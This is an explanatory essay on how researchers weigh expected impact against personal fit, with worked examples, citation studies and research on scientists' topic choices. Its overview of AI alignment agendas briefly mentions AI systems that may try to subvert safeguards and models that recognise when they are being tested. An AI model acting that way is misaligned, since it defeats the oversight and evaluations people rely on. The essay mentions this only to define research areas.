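# Personal fit and expected impact in choosing research problems

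## What do personal fit and expected impact mean in research?

Researchers choose which questions to work on, and one choice can take up years of a career. For example, a statistician who has just finished her doctorate might have job offers from two groups, one that studies how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and one that forecasts crop yields. She thinks resistance is the more important problem, but she would do better work on crops because the data resemble what she already knows and she has ideas about the open questions. Decisions like hers are called problem choice, and they depend on the expected impact of work on each problem and on the researcher's personal fit with it.

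### Expected impact and marginal value

Expected impact is the probability-weighted value of the results that work on a problem would produce. To estimate it, she lists the ways the work could turn out, gives each a probability p and a value v, and adds up the products:

expected impact = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Suppose five years of typical work on resistance has a 5% chance of a result worth 1,000 units and otherwise achieves nothing, while five years on crop forecasts has an 80% chance of a result worth 40. (A unit can be anything she cares about, such as a year of healthy life.) The expected impact is 50 units for resistance and 32 for crop forecasts, so resistance has the higher expected impact even though the work will most likely achieve nothing.

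Success in research is very uneven. *Personal fit*, an article by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a study of expert performance in which the most prolific tenth of workers in a field produced about half of all contributions, while the less productive half produced only about 15%. The article suggests that in such fields one can roughly estimate expected impact by ignoring middling outcomes and multiplying the value of an outsized success by its probability. This shortcut is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the probability of a rare event, which is probably the number she knows least about.

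She also has to ask who is already working on each problem. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, a reference page from the movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, a thousand people have each produced 10 units of expected value in an area, but one more person would add only 5. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to join them is 5, even though the average value of work in the area is close to 10. Returns usually diminish in this way, plausibly because the people who arrive first take the most promising questions. So the problem that deserves the most researchers overall may not be the one where an additional researcher would add the most.

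Marginal value is what one more researcher of average productivity would add, given who already works on the problem. If hundreds of laboratories study resistance and a handful study crop forecasts, the statistician could find that crop forecasts have the higher marginal value without changing her mind about which problem is more important. Marginal value is defined for an average researcher, so it leaves out anything particular to her.

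### Personal fit, and what people mistake for it

That is where fit comes in. 80,000 Hours defines it for jobs, in a footnote, and the definition carries over to research problems:

personal fit = a person's long-run productivity on the problem ÷ the average productivity of others likely to work on it

If the statistician would produce six useful results on crops in a decade, and the others likely to take up that work would average four, her fit is 1.5. This ratio compares her with the people likely to do the work, not with people in general, so it is lower for a problem that attracts very strong researchers, even if her own work there would be just as good. It also reflects the long run, so a slow first year counts for little.

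80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How to find the right career for you*, also describes fit more loosely, as a person's chance of succeeding compared to average. This measure can differ from the ratio. For example, someone who succeeds as often as everyone else, but whose successes are three times as large, has an unusually high average output. The ratio is more useful because one can multiply it by the value of the problem.

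People often mistake liking a subject for being a good fit for it. In *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, Joris (2024) described conversations with newcomers to effective altruism at an event. Many of them planned to work on causes they already cared about, such as climate change or gender equality. Because they had studied the subject and felt motivated by it, they concluded that their fit was very good, and therefore that this work must be the highest-impact thing they could do. Joris thought many of them had overestimated their fit, underestimated how much problems differ in importance, or were attached to a particular cause while believing they were trying to do the most good. Joris suggested looking for high-impact options first and then considering fit.

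One event can't show how common the mistake is. But Mjreard, a commenter on the post, gave a good reason to expect it: people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for a vague factor in the argument that they can claim to know better than anyone else, and then raise their estimate of it. Their own ability fits that description very well.

Other commenters objected that motivation and existing ties to a field are a large part of fit. Someone who moves into AI safety without much enthusiasm has to compete with people who already have expertise there and find it easy to work hard. This seems right, and a commenter from 80,000 Hours agreed that motivation raises fit, though it is only one factor among many. Another commenter noted that few people give Joris's advice to researchers who chose to study the inner mechanisms of AI models because they already liked that work. The complaint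 is fair, since the advice applies equally to them.

According to the career guide, a century of studies of hiring tests found that the match between a person's interests and those of people in the job correlated 0.24 with performance, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The studies covered jobs of every kind and mostly followed people for a couple of years, so the figure for research problems could well be different. I would be surprised, though, if interest were a near-perfect guide.

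Prior study is harder to separate from fit, partly because studying a field also makes a researcher like it more. A contributor to the forum discussion *How fungible are interests* remarks that familiarity can build a passionate interest that is hard to let go of. Knowing a field also gives a researcher a head start, since learning a new one takes time she could have spent on results. But fit concerns the long run, so the head start matters only to the extent that it would remain after several years. In the same hiring studies, years of relevant experience correlated only 0.07 with performance. This is weak evidence that the head start disappears, because years in a job are a crude measure of how well someone knows the literature on a problem, but it is a reason not to assume that the head start lasts.

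The last source of confusion is general ability, meaning whatever raises a person's output on every problem alike, such as intelligence or stamina. The 80,000 Hours ratio includes it. A very able researcher will therefore have a fit above 1 almost everywhere, and a high fit with one problem gives her no reason to prefer it to another. What helps her choose is match, the part of her output that depends on the pairing of this person with this problem. A simple model separates the two:

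fit = general ability × match

Say the statistician's general ability is 2, and her match is 1.5 with crops and 0.75 with resistance. Multiplying ability by match gives fits of 3 and 1.5, so she would outdo the usual researcher on either problem. Her fit is twice as high for crops, entirely because of match (1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2), since general ability cancels. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Personal fit* notes that fit measures absolute advantage, whereas comparative advantage depends on what other people could do instead.

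Match is hard to separate from ability in real careers. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of star investment analysts who tended to drop in industry rankings after another firm hired them away, and takes this as a sign that their success depended partly on their old team and firm. That is probably right, but firms also tend to hire people after unusually good years, so some of those analysts would have slipped wherever they were.

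### What citations measure

Most of the evidence on problem choice uses publications and citations to measure research output, because databases hold millions of them. The publication rate, the number of papers a person produces per year, counts a trivial paper as much as an important one, and a researcher can raise it by splitting one study into three. A paper's citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it, at least reflects whether anyone used the work. Fields differ in how much they cite, so analysts usually divide a paper's count by the average for its field and year. Many studies count only hits. In *SciSciNet*, a large open dataset on scientific publishing, a hit is a paper in the top 5% of citations for its field and year.

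*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compares normalised citations for 87,739 papers with the provisional grades those papers received in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF). The REF is a national exercise in which experts grade research from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Citations and grades were positively correlated in every field, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.5. It was highest in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics, roughly 0.35 in mathematics, and lowest in the arts and humanities. In every field, at least one of the 25 most cited articles did not receive the top grade.

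Some of the gap comes from noisy grading, which lowers any correlation. Each grader had about 370 pieces of work to score in a year, sometimes outside their specialism. The rest comes from people's reasons for citing, such as giving background, disagreeing, or following everyone else who cites the same paper. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a source's "utility" rather than its quality, as *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* recounts.

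Citation counts also fall slowly after a finding is shown to be wrong. *Pandora's Box* summarises a comparison across three large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general science. Researchers had cited the studies that failed to replicate more often than those that replicated. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers after a failed replication and estimated that their citations fell by an average of only 14% over 14 years.

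The evidence on whether citations track a paper's value to the world looks contradictory at first. For the 2014 REF, universities submitted case studies of research that had changed something outside academia, and panels graded them. In *Measuring scientific impact beyond academia*, Ravenscroft, Liakata and colleagues (2017) traced some of these case studies back to the underlying papers and found almost no correlation between normalised citations and the grades (0.035 overall and −0.003 in computer science). But in *Science as a Public Good*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that 16.3% of the papers referred to in government documents were in the top 1% of citations for their field and year, as were 18.5% of those in news stories and 10.5% of those in patents, which is 10 to 18 times the share expected by chance.

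The two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues compared papers that found a public use with all papers, most of which never find one. Ravenscroft and colleagues compared only successes, since universities pick their best cases, and it's much harder to rank papers within such a group. Their null result is also fragile, because they could link only 647 of 6,637 case studies to papers, and a different citation measure gave a correlation of 0.418 in computer science. I still wouldn't read too much into citations, because more than four in five of the papers that governments used were not in the top 1%, and a mention in a document doesn't show that anyone benefited.

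Citations can also diverge from value because only people who write papers cite. A hospital that changes its practice because of a study adds nothing to the count. When few researchers work on a problem, there are also few people to cite the work, yet those may be the problems where another researcher would add the most. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) found mostly weak negative correlations between citations and the value of research to Mauritius, a small country with few researchers. ChatGPT supplied the value scores, so the result is only suggestive.

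### AI alignment and its agendas

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than a hundred contributors, note that common definitions cover an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. In practice current research deals with behaviour, because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The field divides into research agendas, lines of work that share an aim and methods and usually involve several groups:

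- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to find out how it represents concepts and arrives at its outputs.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones, for instance by having two systems debate each other.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, which have become harder to trust now that models can often recognise a test.
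- Training-based methods shape a model's behaviour through the data and feedback that developers train it on.
- Control, in the narrower sense that *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives it, is the design of safeguards for getting useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert them.
- Theoretical work includes agent foundations, which aims at precise mathematical accounts of ideas such as agency and optimisation that a plan for aligning much stronger systems might need.

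An agent foundations researcher works much like a mathematician or philosopher, while a lot of control and evaluation work is software engineering and running experiments. The same person could plausibly be much better suited to one kind of work than the other.

Citations are also a doubtful guide to value. Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", in which safety is the motivation for work that has no net value for safety. They see this danger in scalable oversight, among other areas, because developers could use the same techniques to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor. If those developers cited the papers behind the techniques, the papers would count as hits. Early-stage work has the opposite problem, since it can be valuable without being counted. The *Shallow review* tried to include such work but concedes that it mostly failed and ended up with problems on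 which someone can already write a paper.

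## How do fit and impact combine into one comparison?

The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A person's fit with a problem is how many average researchers they are worth on it, so multiplying it by the marginal value gives what they would add:

impact = marginal value × fit

80,000 Hours uses the same formula for careers, with the average impact of an option in place of marginal value. Suppose one more average researcher would add 50 units over five years to work on antibiotic resistance and 32 to crop forecasts. The statistician's fit is 1.5 for resistance and 3 for crop forecasts, so she would add 75 units to resistance and 96 to crop forecasts. She should choose crop forecasts, even though resistance is the more valuable problem.

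### The break-even ratio

Crops are the better choice for her whenever 32 × (fit with crops) is greater than 50 × (fit with resistance). Dividing both sides gives

fit with crops ÷ fit with resistance > 50 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.6

The number on the right is the break-even ratio, which is how many times more productive she must be on the less valuable problem for it to be the better choice. Her fit for crops is twice her fit for resistance, which is above the ratio, so she should work on crops. If an average researcher added 100 units on resistance, the ratio would be about 3.1 and she should work on resistance instead.

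Both parts of the formula must refer to the same average researcher. If resistance attracts unusually strong people, her fit with it is lower, but an average researcher there also adds more, and the two effects cancel. Her comparison would be wrong if she judged her fit against the field's top researchers but judged the field's marginal value by what an ordinary newcomer could do.

80,000 Hours gives an example with a break-even ratio of 2. Someone expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, B could be the better choice even if A is up to twice as valuable. In the study of expert performance, the top 30% produced at least 2.25 times the average. The top tenth produced half of the total and the bottom half produced 15%, which leaves 35% for the people in between. The better half of that middle group must have produced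 at least 17.5%, so the top 30% produced at least 67.5% of the total. Some of them were lucky, though, and nobody can plan on that.

The formula also assumes that she adds a researcher to the field. If the number of posts is fixed, she keeps somebody else out, and her impact in that post is closer to

marginal value × (her fit − the fit of whoever would have had the post)

If a research job would otherwise have gone to an average researcher, hiring another average researcher adds nothing, while hiring someone twice as productive adds an average researcher's output. This is why 80,000 Hours notes that being harder to replace could make the advantage of option B even larger. The example is an extreme case, since the person who misses out on the job usually does something useful elsewhere.

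Marginal value is harder to estimate than personal fit. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits marginal value into the good done by solving the whole problem, the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve, and the resources it already has. For example, if solving a problem is worth 10,000 units of good, and doubling its current 100 researchers would solve 10% of it, the extra 100 people would add 1,000 units, or 10 each.

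The framework scores each part on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the parts. Fit gets between 0 and 4 points, so a potential world leader in a field is rated a hundred times as valuable as someone who has no relevant skills or could not be motivated to work on it. The good done by solving the problem gets up to 16 points, a hundred-million-fold range, so fit can decide between problems of similar value but will rarely outweigh a very large difference.

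### Why general ability cancels

Arguments for taking fit seriously often start from how much people differ. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), 80,000 Hours reviewed the research and found that the top 10% of performers account for from about a quarter of output in many regular jobs to almost all of it in the most uneven fields. It concluded that scientific output is partly predictable and heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outliers produce much of the total. From this it inferred that a researcher might do well to switch paths for a small increase in relative fit, because moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times.

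But switching may not move her up the ranking at all. General ability cancels out when one person compares two problems, so the statistician's fit would be twice as high for crops whether her ability were 2, 10 or a half. Only match should affect her choice, but differences in fit between people reflect both ability and match. If those differences come mostly from ability, someone at the 80th percentile on one problem will be near the 80th percentile on the next.

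The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a person's match with one problem is independent of their match with another. The median gap between two people is the same in every row, but the median gap between two problems for the same person shrinks quickly from one row to the next.

| Share of the variation that comes from match | Typical gap between two people on one problem | Typical gap between two problems for one person |
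|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |

So a study could find enormous differences between scientists even if it hardly mattered which problem each of them picked. The evidence that output is predictable doesn't help much either. 80,000 Hours mentions that high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck, but general ability alone would produce both results.

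The same review makes a better argument for fit, which is that small advantages compound when a project succeeds only if every step goes right. A researcher with a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right finishes 35% of the time, and one with a 95% chance finishes 60% of the time. A slightly better match could therefore matter a lot if it helped at every step. We would need evidence to know how large the effect of match is in practice, and the spread between people doesn't measure it.

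### Allowing for error

The statistician can only guess at her fit and the value of each problem. She should move each guess toward the average in proportion to how unreliable it is, an adjustment called shrinkage.

OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* gives the basic rule that when two measurements correlate at r, the best prediction of the second is r times the first, with both expressed in standard deviations from their averages. If a researcher's assessment of her own productivity correlates 0.6 with the truth and puts her one standard deviation above average, her best guess should be 0.6 standard deviations above average.

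To turn this into a multiplier, let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of her productivity across the problems she might choose. A felt advantage of d standard deviations is then worth a factor of

exp(r × s × d)

With s and d both equal to 1, the factor is 2.7 if she judges herself perfectly (r = 1), 1.8 if r is 0.6, and 1.35 if r is 0.3. The spread between people overstates s because it includes general ability. If match makes up a fifth of the variation in the table above, s is about 0.45, and one felt standard deviation at r = 0.6 gives a factor of only 1.3.

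Beliefs about importance need the same treatment. Suppose she believes that one problem is K times as valuable as another, and that her error is random and unrelated to the truth (statisticians call this classical measurement error). Her best guess at the real ratio is

K^(r²)

If she believes the gap is tenfold and r = 0.5, the adjusted gap is 10^0.25, or about 1.8. The exponent is r² rather than r because K is a raw ratio. Random error spreads her beliefs out more than the truth, so one factor of r corrects for that extra spread and the other is the ordinary shrinkage toward the mean.

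This correction is severe. At r = 0.5, the formula would cut a 10,000-fold difference to tenfold. But people who compare problems professionally make a similar correction informally. 80,000 Hours reports that its scores imply some problems are 10,000 times as effective to work on as others, but that it doesn't believe the differences are that large. Its staff treat a difference of three points or fewer, a factor of up to about 30, as close to a toss-up.

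After shrinking both guesses, she should choose the problem that suits her if her advantage in fit is still larger than the gap in value. Say she thinks she would be three times as productive on crops and that resistance is ten times as valuable. If r is 0.5 for both beliefs, the numbers shrink to 1.3 and 1.8, and she should still choose resistance. Shrinkage can never change the decision when the two beliefs are equally reliable, because it reduces both logarithms by the same proportion. But if she judges fit more reliably than value, with an r of 0.8 for fit and 0.5 for value, the threefold advantage shrinks only to 2.0, which is more than 1.8, and she should choose crops.

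The values of r in this illustrative model are invented, though there is some evidence on how accurately researchers judge their own ability and the importance of their topics. The model assumes that the logarithms follow bell curves, that she had no reason to favour either problem before she formed her estimates, and that she is about equally uncertain about both. It also assumes that her errors about fit and value are unrelated, which is probably the least realistic assumption. Someone attached to a problem may overrate both its importance and her own talent for it. Multiplying the two estimates then compounds the mistakes, and shrinkage for random error will not remove them.

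### Where multiplication fails

When most of the value comes from rare successes, multiplying fit by impact still works, but only if fit measures a researcher's relative chance of such a success. If typical work on resistance has a 5% chance of a major result, a researcher who writes twice as many papers as average has a fit of 2 only if her chance is 10%. Her chance could easily be lower if she writes the kind of paper that never leads to a major result, but it could also be higher. If only results at least two standard deviations above the average are worth anything, an average researcher has a 2.3% chance of achieving one. Someone whose results are typically half a standard deviation better has a 6.7% chance, which is almost three times as high. A modest advantage in ordinary work can therefore mean a much larger advantage in achieving rare successes, although few people have had enough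 of them to know whether they have that advantage.

Minimum skill thresholds are a more serious problem. The formula assigns half the value to someone who is half as productive, but on some problems that person might contribute nothing. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), a guide to careers in making very capable AI safe, says that theoretical alignment work seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. Someone with only two of the three may make no progress.

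People in the field have disagreed about how good a researcher must be to contribute to AI alignment. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022), a post addressed to effective altruists, describes one camp that thought alignment needed a handful of people at John von Neumann's level, so even a researcher at the 99th percentile would be basically useless. Others, including people at the AI safety group Redwood Research and the AI developer Anthropic, thought that merely very good researchers could contribute through engineering and interpretability.

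If the first camp is right, general ability no longer cancels out of the comparison. Suppose two researchers both have a match of 2 with theory and 1 with experiments, but one has a general ability of 1 and the other has 2. Their productivity on theory would be 2 and 4. If theory work is worthless below a productivity of 3, the first researcher should run experiments, while the second may well do better working on theory.

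Fit multiplies harm as well as benefit, so a researcher who is three times as productive on a harmful project does three times the damage. Taking logarithms doesn't help when impact is negative, because negative numbers have no logarithm. In a case Ngo discusses from scalable oversight, narrowing the gap between what a model can produce and what it can recognise as good might simply make the model more capable, which could be good or bad. Ngo thinks that getting the model to explain to people the flaws it can already recognise is clearly an advance for alignment.

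A researcher's skills may also affect the good and bad outcomes differently. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 120 units of harm, for an expected value of +12. A researcher who doubles both outcomes raises the expected value to +24. One who doubles only the harm, perhaps because she is very good at building techniques but poor at seeing how others will use them, lowers it to −36. Since no single fit number covers both cases, a researcher would need to estimate the good and the harm separately.

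Motivation complicates the comparison because it depends on the problem. According to 80,000 Hours, a person who finds an area totally demotivating will have almost no impact there, however valuable the area is. Her estimate of match can include this effect if it counts the years after she would have given up. But many researchers work harder on a problem because they think it matters, and if they stop thinking so, their fit falls along with their estimate of its value. The two factors are then not independent, so a mistake about importance reduces impact more than the formula suggests. 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how much their passions can change, which makes current enthusiasm an unreliable guide.

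### Impact first or aptitudes first?

Nobody can estimate fit and value for every possible problem, so people need to narrow the list in some order. 80,000 Hours advises people to identify some high-impact paths first and then choose among them by fit. tlevin's version is stricter, advising people to start with the most important option and move down the list only if they have good evidence of a poor fit. In tlevin's example, if technical alignment research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, then adding 0.01% to the good work done on alignment is better than adding 0.1% to the good work done on policy.

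The weak point of this procedure is its ranking of options, which changed in the post itself. In June 2022 tlevin ranked technical alignment research first. An edit in May 2023 kept the rule but withdrew that conclusion and recommended AI governance to most people, because governance now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so. This is only one case, but someone who followed the original advice would have spent less than a year on the top option before the ranking changed. And if r for the original tenfold belief was around 0.5, being twice as productive in policy would have been enough to justify choosing it from the start.

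Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, would start with fit. By 2014, according to *Two interviews with Holden*, he thought that people who want to make a difference should make a high degree of fit a top priority, especially early in their careers. His later approach starts with aptitudes, which are kinds of skill, such as research, communication, software engineering or running an organisation, that people can build in many jobs and then apply to many problems. He suspects that differences between people within an aptitude mostly matter more than differences between aptitudes. He also thinks that people can find out fairly quickly whether they are getting good at something, while finding an open job in their chosen cause depends partly on luck. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), he adds that people who excel at something get to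 know others who excel, and can persuade them to do good, even if their own skill never leads to a job on an important problem.

The best argument for his view is that skills can stay useful when a researcher changes her mind about which problem to work on. Suppose one of two problems will turn out to be ten times as valuable as the other, and each is equally likely to be the more valuable one. A researcher who commits to either now can expect (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 units of value. If she builds a skill that works for both and waits to choose, she gets 10 units, less whatever she loses by not specialising. If the delay itself does little harm, waiting is better as long as she ends up more than 55% as productive as a specialist. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to jobs aimed at reducing the risks of AI. He thinks it is bad to rush into a job that is a mediocre fit, and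 better, if necessary, to stay out of the field while building skills and waiting for a great fit.

His claim about differences within aptitudes is less convincing as a reason to put fit first. He compares outstanding people with mediocre ones, and general ability, which wouldn't change with the choice of aptitude, could explain much of that gap. The claim is also more plausible for aptitudes than for research problems, because running an organisation and proving theorems need very different talents, while two problems in the same field may need much the same ones.

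The shrinkage model can help a researcher decide whether to narrow her list by impact or by fit first. After shrinkage, her best guesses about a factor have a spread of r × s, where s is now the real spread of that factor in logarithms. She should start with the factor that has the larger r × s, because her guesses about it separate the options most. For broad areas, s might be 2 for value and 0.45 for match. If r is 0.5 for value and 0.6 for match, r × s is 1.0 for value and 0.27 for match, so she should start with impact. Between neighbouring problems in one field, s and r for value might both be only 0.3, which gives 0.09, so she should start with fit.

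In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky chose the aptitudes on his list for their potential to help with the long-run future, so he had already applied a rough test of impact. Ngo advises readers to choose among AI safety jobs mainly by fit, because the difference between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs most other differences, but his guide assumes they have already settled on AI safety.

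## How do scientists choose problems in practice?

Scientists rarely record why they picked a problem, but their papers show which problems they picked. Researchers can use these papers to compare the problems scientists chose with the ones they passed over, and to see how often scientists move to new topics and what it takes to get them to move.

### Familiar problems and risky ones

Biomedical chemistry is a convenient place to look, because the chemicals in a paper give a rough idea of its subject. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. They treated each chemical as a point in a network and drew a link between two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million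 links. An algorithm then divided it into clusters of chemicals that often appear together, which roughly correspond to subfields. This gave Foster and colleagues five strategies that a scientist could follow:

- A jump brings in a chemical that was not yet in the network.
- A new consolidation links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge links two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
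- A repeat consolidation goes back to a known link within a cluster.
- A repeat bridge goes back to a known link between clusters.

For example, a 2007 article showed that a small protein fragment protects neurons from kainic acid, a nerve toxin. Both chemicals belonged to a cluster related to neurobiology and nobody had linked them before, so the link was a new consolidation.

Most published work stayed with known links. The table combines the two kinds of repeat into one group and the two kinds of new link into another. Its second column counts links, while the other two refer to whole papers.

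| Kind of work | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations per paper | Success rate needed to match repeat work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The shares barely changed over those 25 years, even though the number of unexplored pairs of chemicals for every known link rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues fitted a model in which scientists pick at random from the available links, with a bias toward some kinds. The bias toward repeating known links had to rise sharply to reproduce the constant shares, so they concluded that scientists were increasingly focusing on established knowledge. That may be right, but the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of chemicals, and the chemicals in most pairs probably have nothing to do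 with each other. If the number of pairs worth testing grew only as fast as the literature, scientists' tastes need not have changed.

Once published, risky papers received more citations on average, with 2.26 more when their strategy was ten times rarer. Their citation counts also varied more, so they were more likely to receive either very many citations or very few.

The data include only projects that led to a publication, so they don't show that taking the risk is worthwhile. Foster and colleagues asked how often a risky project would have to succeed. A project's expected citations are its chance of publication multiplied by the mean citations of published papers of its type, so a new project matches a repeat project if it is 76% (8.38 ÷ 11.00) as likely to succeed. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, new projects would need to succeed 61% of the time and jumps 52% of the time.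 Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the risk is not worthwhile on average.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because nobody observed the failures. On these numbers, a jump would break even if it succeeded slightly more than half the time, which may be achievable. A failed jump may also leave enough data for a safe paper, which would make jumping a better bet. But risky projects may take longer. And if abler scientists attempt more of them, some of the extra citations reflect general ability, and an ordinary scientist who copied the strategy would not get them.

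If citations don't make up for the risk, scientists must take it for some other reason, and Foster and colleagues suggested the hope of extraordinary success. They collected 241,176 articles by winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry, and found that the winners had made more jumps and new consolidations than scientists in general. But they left open whether prizewinners start risky projects more often, are better at seeing which ones will work, or are luckier.

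### What would serve the field as a whole

A strategy that suits a career may be a poor way for a field to make discoveries. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tested this with a similar network that also drew on patents. They measured a chemical's importance by its number of links, and a problem's difficulty by the distance between its two chemicals in the network. They inferred scientists' typical strategy from the published record. Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* explains this strategy in terms of five parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer central chemicals. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues then used a supercomputer to simulate thousands of alternatives on a sample of the network, and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover a given share of the links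 known today.

Scientists typically worked close to central, well-studied chemicals. This is efficient in a young field, where many such experiments reveal something, but in a mature field it produces a lot of repetition. As the field matured, the most efficient strategies became riskier and connected more distant chemicals. Scientists instead concentrated more heavily on central molecules over time, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). The gap between their choices and the most efficient ones was therefore largest in mature fields. Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery substantially, presumably because other scientists could then avoid repeating them.

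The measure of efficiency is crude, though. It values every link equally, and as Ball notes, a chemist can do very useful work on how a known drug acts without adding any link. The simulated scientists also searched for links that real, mostly cautious scientists had already found, so the simulation can't show what a bolder field would have discovered elsewhere.

Daniele Fanelli, who studied research practices at Stanford, raised a more basic objection in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Fanelli thought the recommendations were indisputable but doubted the reasoning. He argued that an observational study cannot show whether scientists choose conservative experiments because of bad incentives or because those experiments are the rational scientific choice. A chemist who skips a distant pair because she knows it almost certainly won't react looks the same in the data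 as one who skips it because she needs a paper before her contract ends. The objection also applies to Foster and colleagues. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with similar knowledge but different incentives.

There is stronger evidence that scientists search locally than there is for why they do. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports a similar pattern for compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists connected only a small percentage of the facts available to them, and they accumulated discoveries faster when the facts started out close together in the citation network.

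### How slowly people move

The chemical networks pool everyone's papers, so they don't show what happens to individuals. In physics, the journals of the American Physical Society label papers with subject codes, which makes it possible to follow a person's interests. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, took 14,715 physicists with at least 16 papers in these journals and compared each physicist's first eight papers with the last eight. They recorded how much of each set fell under each of 67 broad topics, treated the two lists of numbers as vectors g₁ and g₂, and defined the change of interest as

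J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

J is 0 if the mix of topics stays the same and 1 if none of the early topics remains. A physicist who moves from working equally on magnetism and superconductivity to working equally on magnetism and optics scores 0.5.

Most physicists changed little, and the share of people fell exponentially as J increased, though a few changed completely. Jia and colleagues then altered the records to see what produced this pattern. When they replaced each subject with a random one, most physicists appeared to change a great deal, so real moves must usually be to related subjects. When they shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes became rarer than in the real records, so physicists drift over time and tend not to return to subjects they have left. The sample probably understates large moves, since a physicist who left for biology or banking would stop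 publishing in these journals.

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) seem at first to have found the opposite. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated clusters of linked papers as topics. Their main sample was 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. These physicists typically had around four topics, and for half of them the three largest topics covered more than 70% of their papers. The number of topics per career stayed about the same over the last century, but later generations switched topics more often from one paper to the next.

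The two results are compatible because people now tend to work on several topics at once instead of one after another. A physicist who alternates between two topics for thirty years switches constantly but has a J close to 0. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) also points out that counts of switches don't distinguish a move to a neighbouring topic from a move to a distant one.

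Zeng and colleagues also found that the most productive tenth of physicists switched topics less than the rest in the first twelve years of their careers, and more later on. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. These correlations are weak grounds for advising young researchers to stick to one topic, because the cause could easily run the other way. A professor with a large group puts her name on her students' papers, whatever their topics, so being productive may lead to switching.

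Money could in principle make scientists change topics faster. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside funds for a particular topic and invites scientists to apply. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls for applications to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. The study measured how close a scientist was to a call by comparing the call's wording with that of the scientist's earlier abstracts, according to the American Council on Science and Health. The American Economic Association notes that this similarity affected scientists' decisions to apply much more than the money on offer did.

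According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size qualitatively small. The figures imply initial funding of about $330,000 a year.

A scientist who moved wouldn't necessarily lose $1 million worth of output. Grants pay for staff and equipment, and scientists who can't keep the money may value an extra dollar of it at far less than a dollar. Switching probably also requires new apparatus and means competing against people with a track record. Myers estimated that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. If so, these grants could be worthwhile because they attract people of high general ability, even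 if moving doesn't improve anyone's fit with their research problem.

### Competition for the most promising projects

Although scientists are slow to move, they respond to how promising a project is within their own field. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each structure would receive from facts that biologists could have known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many earlier papers had covered that protein. They called this prediction the project's potential.

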